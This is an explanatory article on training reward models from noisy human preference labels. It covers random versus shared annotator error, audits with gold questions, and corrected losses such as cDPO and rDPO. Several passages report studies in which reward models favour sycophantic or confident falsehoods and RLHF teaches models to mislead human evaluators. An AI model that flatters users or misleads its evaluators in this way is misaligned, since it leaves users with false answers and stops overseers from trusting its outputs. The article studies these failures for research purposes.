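# Noise-Robust Preference Losses versus Annotator Reweighting in Reward Model Training

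## How preference labels train a reward model and how they go wrong

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number rating how good the response is. Developers of large language models use these scores late in training, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual steps. Developers fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers, then have people pick the better answer from each of many pairs it generates and fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version.

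Many annotators, the people who choose between answers, are paid crowd workers or ordinary chatbot users, and few are experts on the questions they judge. The case for asking them anyway is that judging two answers is far easier than writing a good one, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF. But when annotators don't know the right answer, some of them choose a false one, and the reward model fits those choices along with the rest. Researchers have proposed several remedies. It is hard to establish whether any of them makes a reward model better at telling true answers from false ones, partly because researchers usually measure success by agreement with people.

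### One pair and its label

Suppose a user asks whether antibiotics will get rid of a cold faster. One response reads: "No. Colds come from viruses, and antibiotics only act on bacteria." The other reads: "Yes. A five-day course of amoxicillin clears the infection at its source, and most patients feel well again within 48 hours." An annotator with no medical training finds the second more authoritative and chooses it.

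The prompt, the two responses and the annotator's choice make up one preference pair. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is. Anthropic's early interface, for example, used an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert says almost everyone reduces these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. The training data then don't record how sure the annotator was, or whether she chose a response for its content or its tone.

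Write x for the prompt, y₁ for the chosen response, y₂ for the rejected one and r for the reward model's score. The margin is the difference between the scores:

u = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons, to turn a margin into a prediction. It assumes that people prefer the first response with probability σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), where u is the margin and σ is the logistic function. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a margin of 2 gives 0.88, and a margin of −2 gives 0.12.

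Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average over all pairs of the loss

−log σ(u)

If the reward model scores the amoxicillin answer two points higher, the loss on this pair is 0.13. If it scores the correct answer two points higher, u is −2 and the loss is 2.13. The slope of the loss matters more than its height, because the slope determines how strongly the pair affects the network's update. The size of the slope is 1 − σ(u), which is 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the second, so a wrong label has the most effect on a reward model that ranks the pair correctly.

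One click changes the reward model little. If many annators see the same pair and seven in ten choose the amoxicillin answer, the average loss is lowest where σ(u) equals 0.7, which is a margin of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, in favour of the false answer. The training has then worked as designed, because the loss measures only how well the reward model predicts the annotators' choices.

### The same loss without a separate reward model

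Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs directly. It starts from a known result about the last step of RLHF. For any reward r, the best language model π under the drift penalty gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β), where π_ref is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Solving for the reward gives

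r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a normalising sum over all possible responses, far too large to compute. It depends only on the prompt, though, so it cancels as soon as one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another. What remains is a margin made of the language model's own probabilities:

u = β log [π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log [π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)]

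The DPO loss is also −log σ(u), but u is computed differently. A remedy that changes the function applied to u, drops a pair from the average or multiplies a pair's term by a weight doesn't change how u is computed, so it can be used in either DPO or reward model training. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives its corrected loss for DPO and notes that it extends to reward model training. However, gains measured in DPO experiments may not carry over, because those experiments often judge the text that the language model writes rather than whether a reward model ranks two given answers correctly.

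### Random error and shared error

Labels can be wrong in two ways. The first is random error, as when an annotator knows that antibiotics do nothing for a cold but clicks the wrong answer by accident. Such errors don't depend on what other annotators do or on which answer is true. Chowdhury and colleagues model them by reversing each recorded label independently with a fixed probability ε, the flip rate, which they assume is below one half.

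Random labelling errors weaken the recorded preference but don't reverse it. If 90% of people truly prefer the correct answer and the flip rate is 0.2, then 74% of the recorded labels favour it (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). The reward margin that fits the labels falls from about 2.2 to about 1.0. Extra annotators reduce the error. If five people all prefer the correct answer and each mislabels with probability 0.2, their majority vote is wrong about 6% of the time.

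The seven in ten annotators who believe the amoxicillin answer make a shared error, meaning that most annotators mislabel the same pair for the same reason. The margin then has the wrong sign, and collecting more data only makes the estimate of it more precise. A majority vote of five annotators from this pool picks the false answer about 84% of the time, compared with 70% for a single annotator, so adding annotators makes the label more likely to be wrong.

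There is decent evidence that errors of this sort occur. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowd workers mark factual errors in model outputs and compared the marks with their own careful annotation of 300 examples per error type, which they grant is not strictly unbiased. The workers missed factual errors, and missed more of them when the text was assertive. Other workers' ratings of overall quality also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68). Carelessness is a poor explanation, because annotators in another part of the study passed more than 97% of attention checks, which paired a proper answer with one written for a different prompt.

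Something similar happens with medical answers. In one experiment in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 96 lay participants judged whether answers to patients' questions were valid. They accepted 87% of the AI answers that physicians had graded as low in accuracy and 81% of doctors' answers, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI answers came from GPT-3, an old model, and participants rated them one at a time instead of in pairs, but the antibiotics example assumes the same kind of raters and questions.

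Lay annotators can resist a confident falsehood. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) wrote prompts around 266 misconceptions and asked crowd workers, without internet access, to choose between a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception and a truthful one that explained the mistake. The workers tended to choose the truthful answer, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. When the truthful answer was a bare correction, the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the persuasive falsehood higher for 95% of the misconceptions. This was close to a worst case, because each falsehood was the one a related reward model had ranked highest among 4,096 candidates. When the truthful answer included an explanation, the Claude 2 reward model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored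 the falsehood higher 45% of the time.

More recent reward models have the problem in a milder form. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, took factual questions in which the user leans towards a wrong answer and generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The paper also shows that, with unlimited data and choices that fit the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in average score has the same sign as the average log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the share of annotators who choose the agreeing response over the correcting one. Lopsided votes count heavily in this average, so it can favour the correct answer even when the majority prefers the false one on most pairs. For example, if 55% of annotators favour the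 false answer on nine pairs and only 10% do on a tenth, the log-odds add up to about 1.8 − 2.2 = −0.4, which favours the correction.

The best recent measurement suggests that preference datasets contain less shared error than the examples above might imply. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how far responses in three human preference datasets validated the user. In HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected from crowd workers, the chosen response was the more validating one 35.5% of the time and the less validating one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two anonymous models, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which sampled annotators in five countries. Much of the gap came from cases where agreement was appropriate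 because the user was right. On false moral or interpersonal claims, though, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and slightly negative in Community Alignment. Validation is not the same as factual error, but the differences between datasets are a reason not to assume one rate of shared error for all preference data.

### Three remedies

One remedy changes the loss so that wrong labels have less effect on training, or so that their effects cancel out on average. Another removes suspect pairs. *RightDiff* (2026) collected about 109,000 pairs and kept only those where a large language model's judgment matched the original label. The third weights annotators, so that the choices of people judged reliable count for more.

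Weighting annotators by reliability requires deciding what reliability means. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes annotators who provide evidence about a fact from those who have the authority to decide how a system should behave. Whether antibiotics cure colds is a factual question, so expertise matters, and a wrong answer is wrong however many annotators give it. On a question of taste, there may be no error to correct. Coyne also describes two common ways to check annotators, which are comparing their labels with known correct labels and measuring how often they agree with one another. On factual questions, Coyne treats agreement as a sign that annotators are converging on a real standard, but annotators who share a false belief will also agree.

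### Three measures of success

Papers on these remedies report improvements of different kinds, often under the same word, "accuracy".

Preference accuracy is the share of unseen pairs on which the reward model gives the higher score to the response that annotators chose. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines it this way, with half a point for a tie. Win rate is how often human or automated judges prefer the final language model's answers to those of another model. Factual accuracy is calculated the same way as preference accuracy, but on pairs whose correct response an expert or a checkable source has established.

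A reward model can gain preference accuracy while losing factual accuracy. Suppose a test set has 100 pairs, each with one true and one false response, and annotators chose the true response in 70 pairs and a confident false one in 30. Early in training, the model scores the true response higher in 60 of the 70 pairs and 20 of the 30. Its factual accuracy is 80%, and its preference accuracy is 70% because it matches the annotators on 60 pairs in the first group and 10 in the second. With further training, it learns to favor confident answers, and now scores the true response higher in 68 of the 70 pairs but only 5 of the 30. Preference accuracy rises to 93%, while factual accuracy falls to 73%. A remedy that reversed this change would improve factual accuracy but appear to fail when tested on the annotators' own labels, because preference accuracy would drop from 93% to 70%.

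Real reward models show the same split. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models against human votes from Chatbot Arena and against pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer from five benchmarks. The study also used nine of them to train the same small language model with DPO, then collected 12,190 votes on the results. Arena scores are ratings computed from such votes, so they serve the same purpose as a win rate.

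| Reward model | Matches human votes | Picks the correct answer (five benchmarks) | Picks the correct answer (general knowledge only) | Arena score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% | 77% | 1216 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 63% | 68% | 1173 |
| NaiveVerbosityModel | 59.8% | 46% | 48% | not used |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 64% | 62% | 1200 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 56% | 54% | 1173 |

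NaiveVerbosityModel is a baseline that evidently just picks the longer answer, since it matched voters only 6% of the time when they preferred the shorter one. Yet it predicts human votes better than two serious reward models. Replacing the Skywork model with this length rule would raise preference accuracy by three points but lower accuracy at identifying correct answers by ten points, to below chance. The rows compare separate models rather than one model through training, so they don't show how often a given remedy would cause such a trade.

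Win rate is not enough to judge a remedy either. Across the nine trained models, preference accuracy predicted the Arena score better than the correctness measures did. Frick and colleagues attribute this to correctness and human preference not always aligning. Preference accuracy and the Arena score both come from votes on the same site, so a remedy could raise both while factual accuracy stayed the same or fell. Conversely, in an experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), researchers replaced the learned reward with one that always rewarded the correct answer. Correctness went up, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, the model's explanations were unconvincing, and evaluators often marked themselves unsure.

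Factual accuracy also has a limit, since it describes the reward model and not the language model trained with it. In *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark built on answers of known correctness, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that even a top-scoring reward model could give poor results in RLHF when it came from a different model family than the language model.

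## Finding out what kind of error the labels contain

The choice of remedy depends on whether labeling errors are random or shared across annotators. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points to error rates above 20% in many preference datasets, but an error rate doesn't distinguish the two kinds of error, whether it comes from hand-checking or an automatic estimate. A developer can find out which kind the labels contain before training anything by running a pilot audit that collects several labels on each of a few hundred pairs with known answers.

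### Why agreement is not enough

Agreement between annotators is cheaper to measure, since it needs no correct answers. Suppose two annotators judge a pair independently and each picks the correct response with probability a. They agree when both are right, which has probability a², or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − a)²:

P(agree) = a² + (1 − a)²

At a = 0.7 the agreement rate is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. At a = 0.3 it is 0.09 + 0.49, also 0.58. Annotators who are usually wrong about antibiotics therefore agree with each other as often as annotators who are usually right about them. Any agreement rate A above one half is consistent with two accuracies, (1 ± √(2A − 1))/2, and we can't tell from the labels which is correct.

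Adding annotators doesn't help distinguish a = 0.7 from a = 0.3, because five annotators are unanimous about 17% of the time in both cases. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) advises against raw percentages and recommends measures such as Cohen's kappa, which subtract the agreement expected by chance. But kappa doesn't distinguish the two cases either if the correct response appears equally often on the left and the right, because it is then 0.16 in both.

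Annotators can agree closely on labels that are useless. Kraus and Kroll describe how UCLA researchers, aiming for high agreement, sorted television programmes by type of violence and put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime series. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, crowd workers also agreed fairly well on which responses contained factual errors (0.64 on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect). But in the next experiment, workers from the same platform marked factual errors in 4.3% of ordinary outputs, while the researchers found them in 20.3%.

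### A pilot audit

The audit needs about 250 gold questions, which are pairs with known answers. They should resemble the training data in topic, length and tone, because accuracy on trivia is a poor guide to accuracy on medical advice. Five annotators from the regular pool label each pair independently, with the usual interface and instructions.

It is best not to tell the audit annotators that the audit concerns accuracy. Hosking and colleagues found that workers who had just checked responses for a list of errors gave quality scores that tracked those errors more closely. A hint about accuracy would therefore make the audit labels better than the training labels.

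A language model is a risky substitute for the expert because its gold answers could contain the same error that the audit is meant to detect. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, studied MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each pair. Three language models acting as judges all agreed with the crowd workers more often than with the experts, by about 4 to 7 percentage points.

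The developer then sorts the pairs by whether the majority was right and whether the vote was unanimous. The table gives expected counts for two invented pools of annotators. In both, 80% of individual labels are correct. In the random-error pool, every annotator has a 20% chance of mislabeling each pair. In the shared-error pool, annotators are right 95% of the time on 200 pairs and 20% of the time on the other 50, where the false answer is more convincing.

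| Illustrative pool (250 pairs, five labels each) | Unanimous and correct | Split, majority correct | Split, majority wrong | Unanimous and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | 82 | 154 | 14 | 0 |
| Shared error | 155 | 48 | 31 | 16 |

The last column is the most informative. If annotators make independent mistakes 20% of the time, all five are wrong on about one pair in 3,000, so carelessness is unlikely to explain even two or three such pairs in an audit of this size. The developer should recheck the gold answers first, since a mistaken gold answer produces the same pattern. Wrong majorities are far more common with shared error (47 pairs) than with independent error (14 pairs), so when error is shared, a majority vote is hardly more accurate than a single label.

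Two annotators agree 68% of the time in the random-error pool and 86% of the time in the shared-error pool, so a developer who looked only at agreement would think the pool with the more harmful errors was better. A developer who used the audit only to estimate the average flip rate couldn't tell the pools apart, because the rate is 0.2 in both.

If all five annotators guess, the majority is wrong half the time and the vote is unanimously wrong one time in 32. To separate guesses from shared false beliefs, the developer can collect ten new labels on each pair whose majority was wrong. In the random-error pool, about eight of the ten would be correct. Guessers would split roughly evenly, and annotators with a shared false belief would mostly choose the false answer again. The developer needs new labels because the pairs were selected for having mostly wrong old ones.

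If the majority is wrong on 19% of the pairs in a 250-pair audit, the margin of error is about five points either way. That is precise enough to tell 19% from the 6% in the random-error pool, but not to compare small topics with one another.

Public datasets rarely allow this kind of check. Jha examined four and could use only two. In PRISM, a collection of rated chatbot conversations, no two people rate the same item, and HelpSteer2 was released as averaged scores without annotator identities. On 2,885 MultiPref items, the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, but the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of those items.

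That result shows that two annotators can agree with each other and still disagree with experts, but it is weak evidence of shared error. If each of the four people independently made mistakes about 18% of the time, and there were no ties, the crowd workers and experts would still contradict each other on about 9% of the items where both groups were unanimous. Two labels per group are too few to rule out independent mistakes, so the audit uses five. The experts were also stating preferences, so some of the conflict may be a difference of taste.

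Split votes can also hide an error shared within one group of annotators. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) describes a study in urban India in which participants chose between Verity, a chatbot that declined to prescribe medication, and Max, whose prescriptions many participants took as evidence that care was under way. More educated participants chose Verity 64% of the time, and less educated participants 28% of the time. An even mix of the two groups would choose Verity about 46% of the time, which looks like guessing even though the less educated group clearly favoured Max. The audit table is therefore worth drawing up for each group as well as for the whole pool.

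### Confident wording as a cause of shared error

If the audit finds shared error, the next step is to find its cause. Confident wording is an obvious candidate. Hosking and colleagues found that crowd workers missed more factual errors in assertive text. They varied the tone by giving five language models hidden instructions as they wrote summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One instruction was to answer assertively, as if the model knew the topic well, and another was to answer cautiously, as if the topic were unfamiliar. Separate groups of crowd workers rated the quality of the outputs, marked errors and judged assertiveness. Those marking errors were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

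| Instruction on tone | Outputs in which crowd workers marked a factual error | Outputs in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers' figures come from only about 60 outputs per tone, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could be chance. But the gap between the crowd's 2.2% and the researchers' 24.6% is much too large for that. The cautious outputs may have contained fewer errors because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims.

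Hosking and colleagues also measured how much factual errors matter to overall ratings. They had one group of people score the quality of 900 outputs and another group mark the errors, then fitted a regression that predicted the scores from ten types of error. A refusal to answer lowered the score most, and a factual error lowered it much less. This may understate how much raters care about facts, because the regression relied on error marks from crowd workers, who miss many errors. Workers also marked more factual errors when a response appeared under the wrong question, even though they were told to judge the facts regardless of the question. A bad general impression of the response seems to have affected their judgment of its accuracy.

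The models in that study date from 2023. Later experiments test parts of the finding with newer systems, but none repeats the study exactly. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 crowd workers one AI explanation of a moral judgment, sometimes with a planted omission, contradiction or fabrication. An error was reported by 50.4% of participants when the wording was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. These averages appear to include explanations with no planted error, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms. Tone had no measurable effect on whether participants agreed with the conclusion or trusted the system. Confident wording may therefore make errors harder to notice without making people favour the answer, but only a test with pairs of answers would show whether it changes their choices.

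The size of the effect varies widely. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people judged puzzle moves from the messages that came with them. They accepted 78.3% of wrong moves when the message was generic and 36.4% when it was hedged. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), researchers labelled chatbot answers as high or low in confidence. Average perceived accuracy was 3.77 for the high-confidence answers and 3.62 for the low-confidence answers, a gap of less than a fifth of a standard deviation.

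Assertive errors also seem to be rare in recent models. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) classed only 2.1% of the tested models' wrong answers as assertive, although 75.3% contained no hedge. An audit built on exaggerated falsehoods like the amoxicillin answer would therefore overstate the problem. A better audit would use real model errors and vary whether the correct response is hedged. If annotators choose correctly when both responses are plain but choose the false one when the correct one is hedged, the wording is the cause. If they choose the false response either way, they probably hold a false belief.

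*In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a thesis on crowdsourced fact-checking, found that non-experts' judgments of public statements often matched those of expert fact-checkers. Those workers looked for evidence, consulted several sources and wrote justifications, whereas most preference interfaces ask only for a choice. The workers in the assertiveness study were also allowed to search, so permission alone can't explain why the fact-checking workers did well, but having to give reasons might help. A developer could require a source and a justification in half of the audit. If the unanimous errors mostly disappear in that half, changing the annotation task may work better than correcting the labels afterwards.

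### Asking the same person twice

Showing an annotator the same pair again some days later helps measure random error. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many ratings reflect no settled opinion. They looked for repeats in PRISM, where participants score responses on a 100-point scale, and found 44 cases in which one person's scores differed by at least 15 points when the same model gave the same response to the same prompt. The average gap in these cases was 35 points. One participant gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave a correct answer about burying a geocache a score of 89 and then 15.

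Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 cases as "non-attitudes", meaning ratings from someone with no real preference. They attributed 14 to preferences that people construct on the spot from whatever consideration comes to mind, four to confusion or inattention, and one to a real but unsettled opinion. Seven of the eight cases involving factual questions were classed as non-attitudes. The researchers acknowledge that these classifications are interpretations, because nobody can observe what the participant was thinking.

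The 44 cases don't give an error rate, because the analysis left out everyone who was consistent. The paper reports rates for similar prompts in PRISM, but gives 19.9% in one place and 54.9% in another at the same similarity threshold. The higher figure seems to include prompts that received different responses, which people may reasonably score differently. A change of 15 points also doesn't necessarily reverse a choice between two responses.

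Repeated choices between pairs are closer to what a reward model learns from. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. If each person had a stable preference and made independent mistakes, the agreement formula would give an error rate of 20%, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The sample is small, and the comparisons concerned personalised answers, where people may simply change their minds. On a factual pair, at least one of two opposite choices must be wrong, so if annotators reverse themselves on 32% of such pairs, at least 16% of their labels are wrong.

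An annotator can be consistent and still have a high error rate. Someone who believes that amoxicillin cures colds will choose that answer both times. As with two annotators, the agreement formula can't distinguish a low error rate from a high one when it compares one person's repeated choices, so someone who repeats 90.5% of her choices might have an error rate of either 5% or 95%.

Liu and colleagues propose repeated labels as a check on annotators, and their model makes the limitation plain. They assume that an annotator judges a pair carefully with probability η and otherwise picks at random, so that two labels on the same pair agree with probability

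1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ allows for some inconsistency even when the annotator is careful. The formula contains no term for the correct answer. A careful annotator with a false belief gets a high score, which makes sense for the questions of taste that Liu and colleagues have in mind but not for factual ones. Ghafouri and colleagues likewise call consistency necessary but not sufficient for a valid rating.

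Repeated questions are more useful when combined with gold questions. Suppose two annotators each answer 70% of the gold questions correctly. If one chooses the same answer only 58% of the time when a question is repeated, independent mistakes explain her errors. If the other does so 98% of the time, he is probably making the same mistakes each time, and comparing his errors with other annotators' will show whether they make the same mistakes.

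Removing inconsistent annotators can, however, shift the labels in one direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale than the other half did. Keeping only consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Because these are judgments of harm, there is no independent answer to show which half was closer to the truth, and the researchers leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

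For routine use, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting 15–20 repeats per person. That is enough to estimate the consistency of a whole pool and to catch someone who answers at random, but too few to rank individuals, since an 85% repeat rate measured on 20 items has a margin of error of about 16 points. Checking annotators against an expert also takes many labels. On three of the four preference datasets that Liu and colleagues studied, judging whether one annotator was working carefully took roughly 100 to 500 checked labels, mainly because so many pairs were close calls.

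## Correcting the loss with one assumed error rate

An audit on gold questions estimates how often a recorded label is wrong. The easiest remedy is to put this error rate into the training loss and keep every pair in the data. This changes only the function applied to the margin, so it doesn't require annotator identities or repeated labels.

The correction assumes random error, with one flip rate ε for every pair and every annotator. If the labels contain shared error, the same formulas give different results, sometimes worse than leaving the loss uncorrected.

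### Three losses from one flip rate

Suppose a reward model predicts that people truly prefer the recorded choice with probability σ(u). There are two ways the annotator could have recorded that choice. Either she preferred that response and labelled it correctly, or she preferred the other one, which has probability σ(−u), and mislabelled it. The probability of the recorded label is therefore (1 − ε)σ(u) + εσ(−u), and the loss that makes the recorded labels as probable as possible is

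exact likelihood: −log[(1 − ε)σ(u) + εσ(−u)]

A second loss takes the average of two logarithms instead of the logarithm of an average:

cDPO: −(1 − ε) log σ(u) − ε log σ(−u)

This is label smoothing, a standard technique for training classifiers, applied to preference pairs. Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, proposed it for noisy preferences in 2023 under the name conservative DPO. Chowdhury and colleagues show that it is never smaller than the exact-likelihood loss, so it is a rough upper bound. They also note that another group had already trained reward models with the same formula and found that it worked better than the plain loss on noisy data.

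Chowdhury and colleagues wanted a loss that equals the clean-label loss on average, and neither of the first two does. Their robust DPO loss subtracts the reversed-label term where cDPO adds it, and then rescales:

rDPO: [−(1 − ε) log σ(u) + ε log σ(−u)] / (1 − 2ε)

For example, suppose the flip rate is 0.2 and the model puts the truly preferred response ahead by a margin of 2.2. The plain loss on the correct label would be 0.105. The rDPO loss is −0.628 if the annotator recorded the correct label and 3.038 if not. Its average is 0.8 × (−0.628) + 0.2 × 3.038 = 0.105, the same as the plain loss. The two are equal at every margin, provided that ε is the real flip rate.

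The cDPO and rDPO losses are more alike than they look. Because log σ(u) − log σ(−u) equals u, they simplify to

cDPO: −log σ(u) + εu

rDPO: −log σ(u) − [ε/(1 − 2ε)]u

The cDPO and rDPO losses each add a term linear in the margin to the plain DPO loss. This term penalises a large margin in favour of the recorded choice in cDPO and rewards one in rDPO, although both methods start from the same assumption about errors.

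### How hard each label pushes the margin

The push that one label gives the margin is the slope of the loss, which for the plain loss is σ(−u), the same as 1 − σ(u). For cDPO it is σ(−u) − ε, and for rDPO it is σ(−u) + ε/(1 − 2ε). The exact-likelihood push is less tidy:

(1 − 2ε)σ(u)σ(−u) / [(1 − ε)σ(u) + εσ(−u)]

The table gives all four at a flip rate of 0.2. A negative margin means that the model disagrees with the recorded label.

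| Margin in favour of the recorded choice | Plain loss | cDPO | Exact likelihood | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 1.33 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 1.21 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.01 | −0.19 | 0.01 | 0.34 |

Under cDPO the push reaches zero when σ(−u) equals ε, at a margin of log((1 − ε)/ε), or about 1.39 here. Beyond that point the push is negative and lowers the margin. A pair with a single label therefore has a finite best margin, so the loss does not push even a network large enough to memorise its training data towards extreme confidence about any one click.

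The rDPO push never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), or 0.33 in this example, so the loss on a single label keeps falling by at least that much for each extra point of margin, without limit. The plain loss on a single label also keeps falling as the margin grows, but its push has almost vanished by a margin of 5. With rDPO, the margin stops growing only if there are opposing labels on the same pair or on similar ones, or if training ends early. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so in practice the limit has to come from similar pairs or early stopping.

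The top two rows also show that when the model already ranks a pair correctly, a wrong label pushes it in the wrong direction even harder under rDPO than under the plain loss. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that correct labels get the same extra push and outnumber the wrong ones. Only the exact-likelihood loss discounts a label that contradicts a confident model. This is useful if the model is right, but if it is already confident in a wrong ranking, the loss discounts correct labels in the same way.

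### When the errors are random

With many labels on a pair, one can work out where each loss is lowest. Let q be the share of annotators who recorded the first response as better. The plain loss is lowest where the predicted probability σ(u) equals q. Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, derived the corresponding value for a smoothed loss:

σ(u) = q + ε − 2qε

This is the same as (1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q), which is what q would become if someone flipped the recorded labels a second time at rate ε. Smoothing adds the noise again instead of removing it. The rDPO and exact-likelihood losses are both lowest at

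σ(u) = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε)

which undoes the flips. Chowdhury and colleagues fault the exact-likelihood loss for being biased, and its average value does differ from the clean loss. But its lowest point is in the right place, which matters more for training.

In the earlier example of random error, the true preference was 90% and the flip rate was 0.2, so 74% of the recorded labels favoured the correct answer. The plain loss fits that 74%, which gives a margin of about 1.05. cDPO fits a probability of 0.74 + 0.2 − 0.296 = 0.644, for a margin of 0.59. rDPO recovers the true preference, 0.54/0.6 = 0.9, for a margin of 2.2.

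rDPO recovers the true probability and cDPO moves further from it, but the correct answer still ranks higher under every loss. Smoothing multiplies the distance between q and one half by 1 − 2ε, and rDPO divides it by the same number. Neither operation can move a probability across one half as long as ε is below one half. If every pair has ample data and the model is flexible enough to fit each one separately, the correction changes the reward model's confidence but not its ranking of any pair. Factual accuracy depends only on the ranking, so it wouldn't change under these conditions.

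*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) studies losses whose values at u and −u always add up to the same constant. If labels are flipped at random with rate ε, the average value of such a loss is 1 − 2ε times the clean loss plus a constant. For any flip rate below one half, the better of two reward models on clean labels is therefore also the better one on noisy labels, and ε does not need to be known. The paper also allows the flip rate to depend on the true label, but that label only records whether the first or second response won, so this does not cover flip rates that depend on which answer is factually correct.

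Real reward models have to give each response one score and use the same parameters for every prompt, so the pairs aren't independent. The correction can therefore affect ranking even with unlimited data. In an example with four responses, A to D, people prefer A to C 95% of the time, D to C 80% of the time and B to D 80% of the time, and nobody has compared A with B. On the log-odds scale, A is 2.94 above C and B is 1.39 + 1.39 = 2.77 above C, so A should rank slightly above B.

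Random flips at a rate of 0.2 turn the 95% into 77% and each 80% into 68%. A is then 1.21 above C, while B is 1.51 above it, in two steps of about 0.75. The plain loss therefore ranks B over A, and so does smoothing. The rDPO loss restores the original percentages and puts A ahead again. Flips compress a strong preference more than two moderate ones, so undoing the compression can change the order of responses that no annotator compared directly.

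With limited data, smoothing can do better than the corrected loss. Chowdhury and colleagues estimate that rDPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO on clean labels to reach the same performance guarantee. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 0.1, 2.8 times at 0.2 and 25 times at 0.4. The estimate comes from an upper bound for a simplified model, so it describes the trend better than the actual number of pairs needed. rDPO needs more pairs because the corrected loss varies more. In the earlier example, its value on one pair was either −0.628 or 3.038, and only the average was right. Smoothing is wrong on average but less variable, and it may stop a network from memorising mislabelled pairs because it discourages large margins. Either loss may therefore modestly improve ranking accuracy on new pairs, for different reasons, and only an experiment can show which effect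 is larger on a given dataset.

### When annotators share an error

Now suppose the errors are shared and only 40% of annotators choose the true answer. The developer assumes a flip rate of 0.2 as before. The plain loss gives the true answer a probability of 0.40, so the model scores the false one higher. With cDPO the probability is 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.16 = 0.44, so the false answer still scores higher, but by less. With rDPO it is (0.4 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.33, and the margin in favour of the false answer grows from 0.41 to 0.69.

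The formula treats the 40% as a weakened form of a stronger preference and restores its strength. The correction doesn't depend on which answer is true, so it strengthens whatever the majority chose. On the antibiotics question, where three in ten annotators choose the correct answer, rDPO lowers the probability of that answer from 0.30 to 0.17. If two in ten chose it, the corrected probability would be zero and the margin in favour of amoxicillin would have no limit.

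In the shared-error pool from the audit example, a developer would measure an average flip rate of 0.2, even though only 20% of the labels on the 50 hard pairs are correct. With ε set to 0.2, the corrected probability for the correct answer on those pairs is (0.2 − 0.2)/0.6, or zero. The reward model would learn to prefer the false answer on all 50 with as much confidence as training allowed.

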